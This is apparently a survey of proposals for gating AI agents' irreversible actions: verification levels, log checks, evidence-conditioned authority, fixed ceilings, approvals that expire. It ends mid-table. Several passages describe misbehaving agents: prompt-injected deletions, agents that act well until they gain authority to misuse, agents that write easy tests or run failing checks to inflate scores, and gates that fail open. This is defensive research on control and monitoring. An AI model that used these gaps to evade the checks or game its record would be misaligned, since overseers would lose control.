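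Suppose a skill rebuilds a developer's trial database. Its manifest lists three actions: reading a configuration file, editing that file in a way the runtime can undo, and deleting the folder that holds the trial database. The read and the edit run at every level. The deletion depends on the level:

| Level | Evidence required | Irreversible actions freed from human approval | The deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
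| Unverified | None | None | Waits for approval |
| Declared | An authorized signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the listed capabilities | Those the manifest lists | Runs without a prompt |
| Tested | A declaration, plus test runs with destructive agents that all pass the two-way check described below | Those the manifest lists | Runs without a prompt, but the session ends if a later two-way check fails |
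| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill's behaviour stays within the listed capabilities | Those the manifest lists | Same as tested |

If the agent asked to delete the live database instead, the target would not match the manifest. Metere is inconsistent about what happens next. In one part of the paper, the request goes for approval as usual, but in another, the gate denies anything the manifest doesn't list. Denial would make the manifest a limit on what the agent can do, but it would also give skill authors a reason to list more than they need.

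The four levels share two caps. An unverified skill can make reversible changes without approval, and a skill at any other level can also take the irreversible actions on its list. A skill gains this extra permission at the declared level, where the evidence is one signer's statement. Testing and proof take more work but don't allow any further actions, so the scheme gives an organization little reason to do either.

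### Edits that the runtime can undo

A write counts as reversible if it goes through a transaction buffer, which lets the runtime restore the earlier state. A local file edit can qualify. An email, a public post or a deletion on a server that the runtime doesn't control can't. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes an open-source implementation in which the buffer works like this:

1. When an edit runs, the organization's software registers an operation that would reverse it.
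2. If a person, an automatic rule or a later failure calls for an undo, the buffer runs these operations, starting with the most recent.
3. If one of them fails, the buffer logs the failure and continues with the rest.
4. When the buffer is full, it drops the oldest records to make room, and those edits become permanent.

By default the buffer can use half of the computer's memory. If each record took up 100 MB (an invented figure), the 81st edit on a 16 GB machine would make the first one permanent. The gate allowed that first edit because the runtime could undo it, but nobody approved making it permanent. It seems safer to hold new edits when the buffer is full, or to ask a person before dropping a record.

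Restoring a file also doesn't reverse what other programs did after reading it. If a faulty configuration makes a shop charge the wrong prices for an hour, undoing the edit doesn't refund the customers.

### What happens to an approval request

Every irreversible call goes through four states:

1. Request: the agent proposes the action, and the runtime logs the proposal.
2. Decide: a component called the broker approves or denies it, and the runtime logs the decision.
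3. Execute: if the broker approved the action, the runtime carries it out and logs either success or an error.
4. Audit: a shared request number links the records.

The broker is the reviewer in this design. It can ask a person, consult a remote service, apply a policy file or deny everything. It automatically approves the listed actions of a skill at the declared level or above. Even a deletion by an unverified skill reaches a person only if the operator chose a broker that asks one.

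The design fails closed. If a person doesn't respond in time, the broker denies the request, and a runtime with no configured broker should deny every request. The decision can only be "approve" or "deny", so a log that followed the paper exactly would record a refusal and a timeout the same way. However, if someone stops the agent while a request is pending, the implementation returns a "stopped" error instead of a denial.

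### The two-way check

Metere also proposes a test of whether the gate worked, which he calls a biconditional criterion. It requires that every change to a chosen set of files or records match a log entry for an action that the broker approved and the runtime completed, and that every such entry match a change.

Formally, let s₀ and s₁ be the states of the chosen files before and after a run, and let L be the log:

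```
D = delta(s₀, s₁)
S = { r ∈ L : r.type = irreversible.executed and r.ok = true }

The run passes if and only if π(D) = π(S)
```

D is the set of observed changes and S is the set of logged actions. The function π keeps only each item's operation and target, and the comparison counts repeats.

Suppose the log records one deletion, of the trial database. If only the trial database is gone, the run passes. If the live database is gone instead, D contains (delete, live) and S contains (delete, trial), so the run fails. The check also catches actions that bypassed the gate, forged log entries, and actions that failed although the log recorded success.

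By then the live database no longer exists. For a tested skill, the runtime repeats the check between rounds of work and ends the session if the check fails. This can prevent further damage but can't undo damage already done.

The check also does not establish that an approved action was right. An agent can write the wrong data to the right file and pass. The check misses an agent that reads and leaks secrets, and changes that other people make to the same files can interfere with it. Metere acknowledges these limits and calls the check necessary but not sufficient for safety.

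Taken literally, the definition also mishandles reversible edits. When the agent's configuration edit becomes permanent, it appears in D, but S contains only irreversible actions, so a good run fails. A builder would have to add permanent edits to S or leave them out of D.

### What Metere built and tested

The implementation includes the signatures, the approval queue, the log and the buffer. Metere reports that it passes all 356 of its own tests. His company also sells a commercial version.

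By default, the open-source program loads extensions that lack a signed manifest, but with a warning. The strict setting refuses them and requires any extension that uses the network to have at least the tested level. That requirement gives an organization a reason to test an extension rather than rely on a declaration.

Metere tested the two-way check in 27,000 runs, using agents in roles that favoured destructive actions and a broker that approved everything. The check passed all 5,400 clean runs and caught all 21,600 deliberate faults. Each fault breaks the equation by definition, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed, but it is good evidence that the code implements the check correctly. The runs would not have exposed the problem with reversible edits, because the agents only read files or made irreversible changes.

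In another test, language models from ten families generated 4,816 attacks and 4,908 legitimate requests on the messaging services Discord and Telegram. The open-source runtime blocked 76.3% of the attacks and no legitimate requests. According to Metere, the attacks it missed contained no real fault. The runtime also used a filter for sensitive data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the two-way check.

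Neither test compared the four levels or counted the approvals they save. Metere's main argument for the levels is that they reduce approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% later. If skipping approval for the actions listed in the manifests kept the rate at 17%, people would catch more bad actions in total only if more than about 3 in 10 of the bad actions (5 ÷ 17) fell outside the manifests, a share nobody has measured.

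The formal level was only an aspiration in Metere's first paper on the levels. Eight days later, Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, presented three methods for reaching it:

- A program analyses the skill's scripts without running them and works out every kind of effect they could have.
- An interface rejects any call from the agent that needs an unlisted capability.
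- A search tries every short sequence of calls, looking for one that breaks the two-way check. With 10 capabilities and 8 calls, there are about 214 million sequences.

The runtime repeats all three when it loads the skill, so it doesn't have to trust whoever produced the proof. The implementation includes 53 unit tests and a demonstration on a sample skill.

The proof limits which actions the language model can take but doesn't predict which it will take. It also allows a manifest to list more capabilities than the skill needs, so a skill that listed every capability would pass easily and the proof would rule nothing out. The property Metere defines covers kinds of action but not their targets, so a proof that a skill only reads and deletes files would hold whether it deleted the live database or the trial copy. The gate still has to compare the target with the manifest when the agent makes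 the call.

### What a level can miss

A signature identifies who endorsed a skill and shows that nobody has changed its files since. It doesn't show that the skill is safe, so Metere treats a skill with only a signature as unverified. Yet the declared level depends on the signer's reputation. If the signer misreads the skill, the agent can carry out the listed deletion without approval in every later session. A stolen signing key raises the same revocation problem that browsers had with certificates, and Metere leaves open how to remove a skill mid-session when its signer loses the authority to sign.

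A level applies to one exact version of a skill, and any edit cancels it. But the signature covers only the skill's own files. Most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* relied on a prerequisite that the user or agent had to install. A publisher could keep such a prerequisite harmless until a signer had approved the skill, then replace the prerequisite with a malicious version. If the manifest listed the installation command, the gate would let the command run.

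The level may not carry over to another task either, because it describes the skill, while the language model chooses which calls to make. Instructions planted in a document could lead an agent to request a listed deletion at the wrong moment, and the broker would approve it automatically. Testing helps only to the extent that the tests resemble later use. Even if they do, a skill that misbehaves in 1% of rounds has a 78% chance of passing all 25 rounds of Metere's longest run.

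Although the levels are ranked, a higher level doesn't necessarily remove every risk that a lower one does. A signer who reads a skill might notice a malicious purpose, test runs might reveal an action that bypasses the gate, and a proof might reveal a script that needs an unlisted capability. According to Metere's paper on formal methods, a skill can move straight from declared to formal, so a skill at the highest level may never have gone through the adversarial test. A gate that recorded each kind of evidence separately could require the kinds that matter for a given action.

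### Grading a check by the source of its standard

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) presents Verification Autonomy Levels, a more general way to compare checks by where the specification comes from (who or what decides what counts as passing), what a pass guarantees, and how widely the guarantee applies.

| Level | Source of the specification | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model's own claim | Nothing |
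| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or code | The item matches the rules |
| L2 | An objective source, such as a known answer or a measurement | The items checked are correct |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | Nothing is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing, within that domain |
| L5 | A universal verifier | Impossible in general |

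Between L2 and L3 the guarantee changes from correctness to completeness. If C is the set of proposed answers and P(x) means that x is a right answer, then:

```
Correctness:   for every c in C, P(c)
Completeness:  for every x, if P(x) then x is in C
```

In one of Yin's mathematics problems, the correct answers were 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that answer but couldn't reveal that 0 was missing. Similarly, a reviewer that checks every deletion an agent proposes can't find a deletion that bypassed the gate. Metere's two-way check can find one, but only among the chosen files in the run it examined.

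Yin notes that an L2 check can be more accurate than an L3 check, so a level can't replace the probability p in the expected-loss rule. The gradings also need more testing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, AI raters' agreement was 0.77–0.84 with one another but only 0.43–0.55 with Yin. No independent human raters took part.

### Evidence of intent, truth and effect

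Yin also separates three things that objective evidence can establish. For the deletion of the trial database, they might look like this:

| Evidence of | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone authorized the action | The developer's recorded approval |
| Truth | A relevant fact is correct | A lookup shows that the name refers to the trial copy and that no customers are connected |
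| Effect | The action had a particular result | A check afterwards finds the trial copy gone and the live database running |

The signatures and approvals in Metere's design are evidence of intent, and the two-way check compares them with evidence of effect. No level requires evidence of truth about the particular call, and that evidence was also missing in Alexey Grigorev's case.

Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, tested a gate that uses evidence of intent. It allows a risky action only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and it ignores text that merely claims the user agreed. Yin paired it with a check on the details of each call, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list. Without defences, 33% of attacks succeeded. With both checks, none did, and the agent completed all 20 legitimate tasks. The model still requested a risky action in about half of the attacks,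 so the checks, rather than the model, stopped those attacks.

A warning in the agent's instructions combined with a keyword filter also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed none of the legitimate tasks.

Yin designed both the scenarios and the defences, so the results from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, are more informative. On its banking tasks, the two checks cut successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5%, while task completion fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. The checks made no clear difference to attacks in the benchmark's other three settings.

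All three successful attacks in the banking test changed a password. The gate checked recipients against its list, but a password change has no recipient, so the gate let the call through. It had a similar gap for email, because it looked for a field called "recipient" and the email tool used "recipients". In both cases the gate failed open without an outage or error message. A gate that uses Metere's manifests could fail the same way if it couldn't find the target in a call.

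Blocking every risky call that has no recognizable target closes this gap, but when Yin added that rule to a gate for travel tasks, completion fell from 72.0% to 54.6%. Checking each tool's field names at installation would probably stop fewer good actions.

One banking task was harder to fix because the user asked the agent to pay a new landlord whose account number the attackers also used in other tasks. The gate could either permit that account and let the attacks through, or block it and stop the rent payment. A manifest that lists permitted targets has the same limit, because an action on the same target can be right in one task and harmful in another.

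## Authority that rises and falls with current evidence about the agent

A skill keeps its verification level for a whole session, even if the agent's model or surroundings change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes. The design, called ACCA, caps what the agent may do at that moment, and a gate checks each action against that cap.

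The paper's main example is an agent that trades shares. Suppose all its tests took place in calm markets, and prices then start to swing wildly. The agent has the same model, tools and login as before, and the test results are still genuine. But those results are now a poor guide to how it will trade, so ACCA lowers the cap.

### From evidence to a cap

ACCA works from four inputs:

- the ceiling, which the agent's owner sets in advance;
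- the current state, which includes the agent's model, tools and memory, the services it depends on, outside conditions and its recent behaviour;
- the evidence, such as test results and monitoring reports;
- the policy, which determines how much authority the evidence justifies.

It combines them in this order:

1. Set aside any evidence that is no longer valid, for example because it has expired, or that doesn't apply to the current state.
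2. Work out which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as "this model trades reliably".
3. Apply the policy to those claims and the current state.
4. Keep the result within the ceiling.

In slightly simplified notation:

```
E* = { e ∈ E : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X) }
C  = Support(E*)
A  = F(ceiling, X, E*, C, P),   where A ≤ ceiling
```

E is all the evidence at time t, X is the current state, C is the set of supported claims, P is the policy and A is the agent's current authority. F stands for whatever rules the policy contains, so no universal score turns evidence into authority.

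The most useful part of the design is its distinction between valid and applicable evidence. If an agent rewrites its own memory and skills, a test of the earlier version is still an authentic record, but it may not apply to the version now running. A system that checked only whether a test result was genuine and unexpired would still accept the old result.

The result can also set separate limits on the types of action, their value, the environment and the agent's autonomy, and determine whether human approval is needed, rather than assign a single level. At autonomy level A1, the trading agent can analyse shares and propose orders but can't place consequential orders itself. At A3, it can place live orders within its limits. A drop in assurance can therefore stop the agent from trading without stopping its research.

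### A market that changes in mid-task

In one of Shajari's tests, the market moves from normal conditions to ones the agent's evaluation didn't cover, then back. The owner's ceiling is $30,000 per order throughout.

| | Normal market | Unfamiliar market | Normal market again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation evidence | Valid and applicable | Valid but not applicable | Valid and applicable |
| Claim that autonomous trading is safe | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
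| Autonomy level | A3 | A1 | Restored |
| Largest order | $10,000 | $1,000 | Restored |
| Live orders | Allowed | Not allowed; the agent can propose simulated orders for human approval | Restored |
| Authority epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The authority epoch is a version number that goes up whenever the agent's authority changes in either direction. Each approved order carries the epoch in which the system approved it. If a market change moves the epoch from 1 to 2 while an $8,000 order is still waiting, the gate rejects the order because it carries epoch 1. The agent can resubmit the order, but the system will check it against the new limits.

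Shajari tested this rejection separately, and the gate stopped the outdated order before it reached a simulated broker. With a real broker, the market could change after the gate's check but before the broker accepts the order. A check immediately before the call shortens that gap but can't close it. The gap would close only if the broker compared the epochs as part of accepting the order, which the prototype didn't test.

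A single epoch covers all of the agent's authority, so a change to any part of it cancels every pending approval, including unrelated ones. A market that kept switching between "normal" and "unfamiliar" could cause good orders to be cancelled repeatedly. Requiring the market to stay "normal" for a while before restoring authority would reduce these cancellations.

Whether $1,000 is the right limit depends on how much more likely bad orders have become. If the loss from a bad order is proportional to its size, cutting the limit from $10,000 to $1,000 offsets a tenfold rise in the chance that an order is bad. In another test, Shajari gave two policies the same evidence and the same change in conditions. The cautious policy again cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading. The other kept A3 and live trading with a limit of $5,000, which by the same arithmetic would offset about a doubling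 of that chance. ACCA applied both policies correctly, but it cannot determine which estimate of the risk is right.

### When an input goes stale or disappears

Evidence that has expired or no longer applies can't support a claim, so the agent loses whatever authority the policy tied to that claim. If the gate loses contact with the service that publishes the agent's current authority, the gate can use a stored copy only up to a set age. After that, it must block the action or get a completely new authorization.

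A monitor that stops reporting is harder to handle, because ACCA reacts only to changes it detects. If the market monitor crashes just after reporting normal conditions and the system keeps using that report, the agent can go on placing $10,000 orders through a market collapse. ACCA can treat the monitor's health as part of the current state and give each report an expiry time, but somebody has to configure these protections. Without them, the system fails open when a reading is missing, and every later check appears to pass, as in Gemini CLI's checker.

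ACCA also has to ignore changes that don't matter. When Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme, the agent's authority and epoch stayed the same. ACCA uses a map of dependencies to identify which changes matter, for example that a test result depends on a particular model. If the map leaves out a real dependency, ACCA will ignore a change that should have lowered the cap.

The prototype behaved as intended in all six trading scenarios. Its 48 automated tests of the trading setup are good evidence that the code follows the rules, but Shajari wrote both the scenarios and the rules, and the broker was simulated. The tests didn't measure whether lowering authority prevented losses. Recalculating authority took about 3.6 microseconds on average. Shajari timed this on a security-operations setup rather than the trading one, and excluded network calls, databases and the model itself. Gathering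 the evidence would probably take far longer than combining it.

### An agent that earns authority in order to misuse it

In Shajari's model, a good record in simulation or restricted work can also justify giving an agent more authority within the ceiling, although the prototype didn't test this. An agent, or someone controlling it, could exploit this by behaving well until the agent had enough authority to do serious damage.

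A clean record is strong evidence against carelessness. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 tasks without one. But an agent waiting for a chance to misbehave would complete all 500 cleanly, as would a trustworthy agent that made no mistakes. We can't tell these two apart from their records, however long the records get.

The agent may also produce the evidence itself. If it earns authority by passing tests that it chooses or writes, it can make sure they are easy.

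An honest agent can cause a similar problem by changing after it has earned its authority. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failing test. The agent later saves text from an untrusted tool as a rule for its own future behaviour, or hands the next phase of the work to another agent that releases software. The session and its permissions continue, even though the user evaluated only the original agent.

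### A ceiling that evidence can't raise

Zhang and Zhang's reply is to stop relying on the record for the worst case:

1. When the user grants authority, the system fixes a ceiling, a starting level of authority beneath it and a list of changes that the grant can survive.
2. The agent's active authority can shrink at any time. It can grow only when the evidence meets a condition in the grant.
3. The gate removes anything outside the ceiling from every proposed increase. If P is the proposed set of permitted effects and B is the ceiling, the agent gets P ∩ B, the effects that are in both.
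4. Suppose the agent fakes all of its evidence. Its authority can then rise to the ceiling, but no further.
5. The system's guarantee already allowed for everything under the ceiling. The worst case is therefore the same whether the evidence is sound or worthless.

Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang write that this structure makes the objection moot rather than refuting it, which seems right. The agent can still misuse any authority beneath the ceiling, but the record can keep authority away from an agent that would handle it clumsily. An imperfect measure such as a test pass rate may be good enough for that purpose.

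The list of permitted changes deals with agents that change after earning authority. If the provider replaces the model and the list doesn't permit that, the gate suspends the grant even if the next action is harmless. The list can also cover changes in the task, such as moving from testing code to publishing it. Where the gate suspends the grant, ACCA would reassess the agent and might leave it some authority. An agent that intended to misuse its authority from the start doesn't have to change, so neither response helps against it and only the ceiling limits what it can do.

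The central proposition has two parts:

```
If no evidence can raise the ceiling L_max:
    Effects(π) ⊆ Scope(L_max), whatever the evidence rule

If evidence can raise the limit in stages L(1) ≤ ... ≤ L(K),
and the agent can obtain the evidence for every stage itself:
    the guaranteed limit is Scope(L(K))
```

Here π is one run of the agent, Effects(π) is the set of protected effects it causes, such as writing files or sending data, and Scope(L) is the set of effects that authority L permits. The second part means that when trust is granted in levels, the user's worst case depends on the highest level the agent can reach through its own conduct, even if its current level is low.

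The guaranteed limit for Shajari's trading agent is therefore the $30,000 ceiling, even while its current limit is $1,000. The ceiling applies to each order, and an agent can place many. Zhang and Zhang's grants also limit the number of protected actions, so a grant for 20 orders would limit the total to $600,000.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof depends on several conditions:

- Every protected effect passes through the gate.
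- The gate never underestimates what the agent can currently do.
- The gate admits an action only if its checks pass, and a single grant must cover the whole action. The agent can't combine two narrow grants to justify something neither permits.
- Helper agents never receive more authority than the agent that created them.
- The agent can't alter the gate or its records.

The second condition can fail if the gate misses a change to the agent. In Zhang and Zhang's example, an agent has permission to edit code and run local tests. Its software then reloads with a new network tool, but the gate doesn't detect the change. The agent runs a test that sends its output to an outside server. The gate classifies this as an ordinary local test and allows it, and the agent can repeat it without limit.

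The gate must account for what the agent could achieve by chaining permitted actions, or it will underestimate the agent. No program can work this out exactly in every case. For example, an agent allowed to run any script could use one that runs a long program and then deletes a file. The file is deleted only if the program finishes, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine that for every program. Outside services add uncertainty because the gate has no access to how they work.

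The gate therefore needs an overestimate that includes everything the agent could do and perhaps some things it couldn't. If the overestimate fits under the ceiling, so does everything the agent can actually do, though a loose overestimate will block good actions. For an agent that can run arbitrary commands, the simplest overestimate is probably everything its sandbox permits. The guarantee would then depend more on the sandbox than on any analysis of the agent's plans.

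Even if all the conditions hold, the proof covers only individual effects, not their combined effect. An agent with permission to read a secret and to send a message could leak the secret without exceeding either permission. To prevent this, Zhang and Zhang recommend tracking where information flows.

### Choosing the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang don't provide a method for choosing the ceiling, but the expected-loss rule gives a rough one. Suppose a builder thinks that 1 agent in 1,000 would misuse its authority as soon as it could, and that no record can identify which one. The ceiling should then exclude any action that could cause a loss more than 1,000 times the loss from holding it. A longer clean record doesn't justify raising the ceiling, because it doesn't change the 1-in-1,000 estimate.

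A tighter guarantee than the ceiling is possible when it rests on evidence the agent can't obtain through its own actions, such as an outside audit, a fixed waiting period or an evaluation the agent can't run on itself. If deleting a production database always requires such evidence, the agent can't delete one until the evidence arrives, whatever other authority it has earned.

Zhang and Zhang include a person's signature among these kinds of evidence, but only if the agent can't get one just by asking. Anthropic's testers showed that people often approve dangerous requests. The same weakness affects the ceiling, because the proposition rules out only automatic increases. A user deciding whether to issue a larger grant will naturally look at the agent's record, so an agent waiting for a chance to misuse greater authority could still build a record that persuades the user to raise its ceiling.

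The paper proves its results but reports no measurements. It proposes experiments that would count how often a grant lasts longer than the agent it was meant for and how often the system suspends a grant needlessly.

### Promotion and demotion for coding agents

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose a ladder of this kind for coding agents. An agent would earn a level separately for each class of task:

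| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | An accurate record of its edits, and a report to the user on how often it hands back unchecked work |
| L2 | Hand back edits without approval at each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a warning that there was none; little unchecked work; no secrets in the records |
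| L3 | Run several sessions and helper agents that build on each other's work | Exact file versions for every hand-off; checks behind at least 95% of completed claims |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Signed records of where each change came from; independent tests of the finished work |

If a new model returned more unchecked edits than the limit allowed, the agent would automatically drop a level.

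Khan and K S built a prototype of the recording system and ran it on 45 sessions from one developer. After editing code, the agent marked 322 to-do items complete. Of these, 136 (42%) had a check between the edit and the claim, far below the 95% proposed for L3. The sample is too narrow to predict how other agents would score.

The prototype also records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent could improve its score by running tests that fail. Khan and K S plan to record the results and add hidden tests. Hidden tests would be much better evidence for promotion, provided the agent couldn't read them or influence the results. The levels remain a proposal, because nobody has built the part of the system that would enforce them.

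### Required and achieved assurance

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) describes a gate called the Assurance Governor. Before each action, it determines how much assurance the action's risk requires and checks whether the agent has it. For an agent's actions, this can range from nothing beyond the agent's own decision, to a person's confirmation of a draft, to a block until a person authorizes the action.

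The gate records the assurance required, whether the agent met that requirement, and a reference to the evidence. If deleting a database requires a person's authorization and the agent has only a model's approval, the record shows that the agent didn't meet the requirement. The gate could also record a reviewer's timeout as missing assurance. That would avoid the mistake in Codex's early logs, where a software fault appeared as a high risk rating.

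The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual submission, has no status as a standard, and reports no tests.

Zagarella also suggests a rule for changing the requirement over time. A failed check immediately raises it by one level, and only a sustained run of passes lowers it. Zagarella's reasoning is that missing a dangerous failure is usually much worse than a period of extra checking. If someone has tampered with the record of past checks, the gate treats all of them as failures. This fails closed, but it also lets anyone who can damage the record take away the agent's autonomy.

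The draft contradicts itself about when the requirement increases. One passage raises it after any failure, but another leaves it unchanged as long as the pass rate stays above a lower threshold. If that threshold were 90%, one failure in 100 checks would raise the requirement under the first passage but not under the second.

If a single failure raises the requirement by one level, the number of consecutive passes needed to lower it can determine whether a good agent gains or loses autonomy. Suppose that checks fail 1% of the time for a good agent and 5% of the time for a poor one, and that 50 passes in a row lower the requirement by one level. The good agent would have about two increases for every three reductions, so it would gradually gain autonomy. The poor agent would have about 12 increases for every reduction and would stay near the strictest level. If 100 passes in a row were needed,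 even the good agent would have about 1.7 increases for every reduction and would gradually lose autonomy.

No setting of the rule can catch an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave, because that agent would pass every check and reach the most lenient level as quickly as the rule allowed. The draft doesn't require a limit on how lenient the checks can become, so a builder who followed it would have to add one.

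## An insurance approval that no longer supports the action

An approval can go out of date when the facts behind it change, even if the agent hasn't. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented application for commercial property insurance. An agent handles the file and can call a tool, bind_policy, that commits the insurer to cover the property. The insured value is $8.2 million, and the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter to approve a risk of that size. The file must also list each significant exception to the underwriting guidelines separately.

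### From three exceptions to a call to bind

The case unfolds in this order:

1. A parser, software that extracts data from documents, records three guideline exceptions.
2. The agent summarizes them as "one material issue" and recommends binding the policy.
3. A junior underwriter reads the summary and approves.
4. A senior underwriter reviews the three exceptions, corrects the summary and approves.
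5. An inspection company reports a fourth exception.
6. The agent calls bind_policy.

A tool-permission check would allow the call at any point in this sequence, because it establishes only that the agent may use bind_policy. The evidence is sufficient at only one point:

| If the agent binds right after | Tool permission | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its own summary | Valid | The summary contradicts the record, and nobody has approved |
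| The junior underwriter's approval | Valid | The approver has access to the system but no authority over a risk this large |
| The senior underwriter's approval | Valid | Sufficient, if the required documents are on file |
| The fourth exception | Valid | The senior underwriter approved a file with three exceptions |

A gate that also looked for an approval on file would still let the agent bind after step 3. Even a fresh check of the insurer's rules might pass at step 6, because the rules require a senior approval and the file contains one. To catch the problem, the gate needs a record of which facts the senior underwriter approved.

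Bhadane and colleagues treat a missing document as a separate failure. The insurer might require a signed statement of values, in which the customer declares what the property is worth. Without it, the senior approval wouldn't be enough even before the inspection. The gate can detect a missing document only if it has a list of the required ones. It also must not treat a failed lookup as proof that a document or an exception doesn't exist.

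The system can detect the contradiction in step 2 because it stores the parser's three exceptions as facts and the agent's summary as an assertion. If it kept only the summary, the inspector's finding would look like the property's second problem instead of its fourth.

### Permission that lapses when the facts change

Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is the gate's current permission to act on that decision. The gate grants and withdraws allowances like this:

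1. When it grants an allowance, it records every input it used, including the facts, the approver's authority and the version of each rule.
2. New information goes into a log that nobody can edit. If it changes one of the recorded inputs, the allowance lapses.
3. Just before the agent's call runs, the software that holds the credentials confirms that the allowance is still current.

The fourth exception changes an input to the senior underwriter's approval, so the gate withdraws the allowance and makes a new decision. A new decision would be needed even if the inspector later withdrew the finding. A change to the customer's phone number would not affect the allowance unless a rule depended on it.

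The gate's response depends on what is wrong. It requests a missing document, escalates if the approver lacks authority, pauses if it is unclear which rule applies, and denies anything the rules prohibit. These responses are the same for reversible and irreversible actions. Reversibility matters only when some doubt remains about the agent's assessment. The gate may then allow a reversible action under monitoring, but it escalates an irreversible one.

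Weaker evidence therefore permits less consequential actions here, but only when it is weak in one particular way. That seems sensible for insurance, where a junior underwriter's approval of a large risk is not a weaker form of a senior underwriter's approval. The insurer can still continue routine work by requiring the signed statement to bind coverage but not to draft a quote.

### Results from 42 scripted cases

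To test the design, Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases, 27 with failures and 15 without, each a fixed sequence of events. They ran each case, without a language model, through their gate and through a simpler one that checked an action only once.

| | Checked once | Checked again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects, out of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 (65.2%) | 1 (4.3%) |
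| Escalations, out of 43 proposed actions | 5 (11.6%) | 14 (32.6%) |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The difference in harmful effects was nearly certain from the start, because the simpler gate couldn't detect changes. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a gate that rechecked its rules just before each action could catch many of the same problems. The replay is good evidence that the code does what they specified, but it doesn't measure how often approvals become outdated in a real insurer's files. Two of the four authors give email addresses at runctrl.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in the design.

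The one remaining harmful effect came from an action that was valid when the gate released it, but the facts changed before the outside system finished carrying it out. The insurer had to compensate for the result.

The extra escalations could be a serious drawback. There were nine more escalations and 14 fewer harmful effects, but most of the cases contained failures by design. In ordinary work, where most files are clean, people might see many more requests for each problem they prevent, and Anthropic's testers became less careful as prompts accumulated.

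### A supported judgment can still be wrong

The gate can check that the required documents are present, where each fact came from and whether a summary agrees with the record, but not whether a judgment supported by the record is correct. Suppose the agent accurately lists all four exceptions, cites the inspection report and concludes that the faulty sprinklers are an acceptable risk. If a senior underwriter agrees and the facts don't change, the gate will allow the policy even if both are wrong.

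Bhadane and colleagues send such questions to a person, but they accept that a person with an accurate record may still decide badly. A mistake in the record is no easier to catch than a bad decision. If the parser misreads $8.2 million as $2.8 million, the gate will apply the wrong approval rule every time it checks.

### What the approval should cover

An approval can also stop supporting an action because the action itself changes, rather than the facts, as in the insurance case. In the November 2026 opinion piece *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a machinery purchase with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still proves who gave the approval, but she approved a different order. Tsipursky recommends tying the approval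 to the transaction she saw and requiring a new decision if the supplier, destination or total changes materially.

An approval also needs to stop working once the agent has used it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that several agent frameworks store approvals without an expiry time or a single-use mark, so an approved action can run twice if someone rolls a run back and resumes it.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an approval that covers the parameters and the facts, expires, and can be used only once. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorizes the payment. The system marks the approval as used before starting the payment, so a retry can't pay the invoice again.

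A builder then has to choose which facts matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to put a saved copy of some data into use. An audit note and a failed validation would both change the copy's version number, so a check on that number would stop the agent in either case, even though only the failed validation makes the copy unsafe to use. A check on the facts that determine whether the copy is safe would stop the agent only after the failed validation.

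The narrower check reduces needless holds, but like ACCA's map of dependencies, it works only if the list of relevant facts is complete. When Bhadane and colleagues added 10–20 irrelevant events to each of five cases, a gate that reacted to any change in the file made 74 new decisions and withdrew five allowances unnecessarily. The gate that tracked only its recorded inputs made no new decisions and no unnecessary withdrawals, but the researchers had chosen those inputs themselves.

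An expiry time limits the damage from changes that the gate doesn't detect. Suppose a relevant fact changes in 2% of files each day (an invented figure). If the agent binds a policy 30 days after approval, the chance that the approval is stale is about 45%. If approvals expire after five days, the chance is at most about 10%. A log that catches 95% of the changes reduces it to about 3% without an expiry time, and to at most about 0.5% with the five-day expiry.

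No single time limit suits every kind of action. *Approved Too Late* (2026) compared five simulated environments and found that the share of verdicts that would have changed after the same delay ranged from 5.3% to 48.4%. An insurer could reasonably let an approval last for weeks if inspections are rare, but only for hours while an inspection is under way.

### Four responses to a failed check

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker built for cloud systems. The agent holds no credentials that could change a live system. A separate system approves each proposal and signs a certificate. Like a Faramesh permit, the certificate covers one exact action, records the evidence behind the approval and expires. It also contains a single-use number. When the agent wants to act, the broker checks the request against the certificate and the live system. If every check passes,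 the broker creates temporary credentials and makes the change itself.

Suppose an agent has a certificate to open a firewall port to part of a network, and an engineer shuts that part down before the agent acts. The agent's request still matches its certificate, but the broker blocks the change because the live system no longer matches the evidence.

The broker has four responses:

| Response | Typical cause | What happens next |
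|---|---|---|
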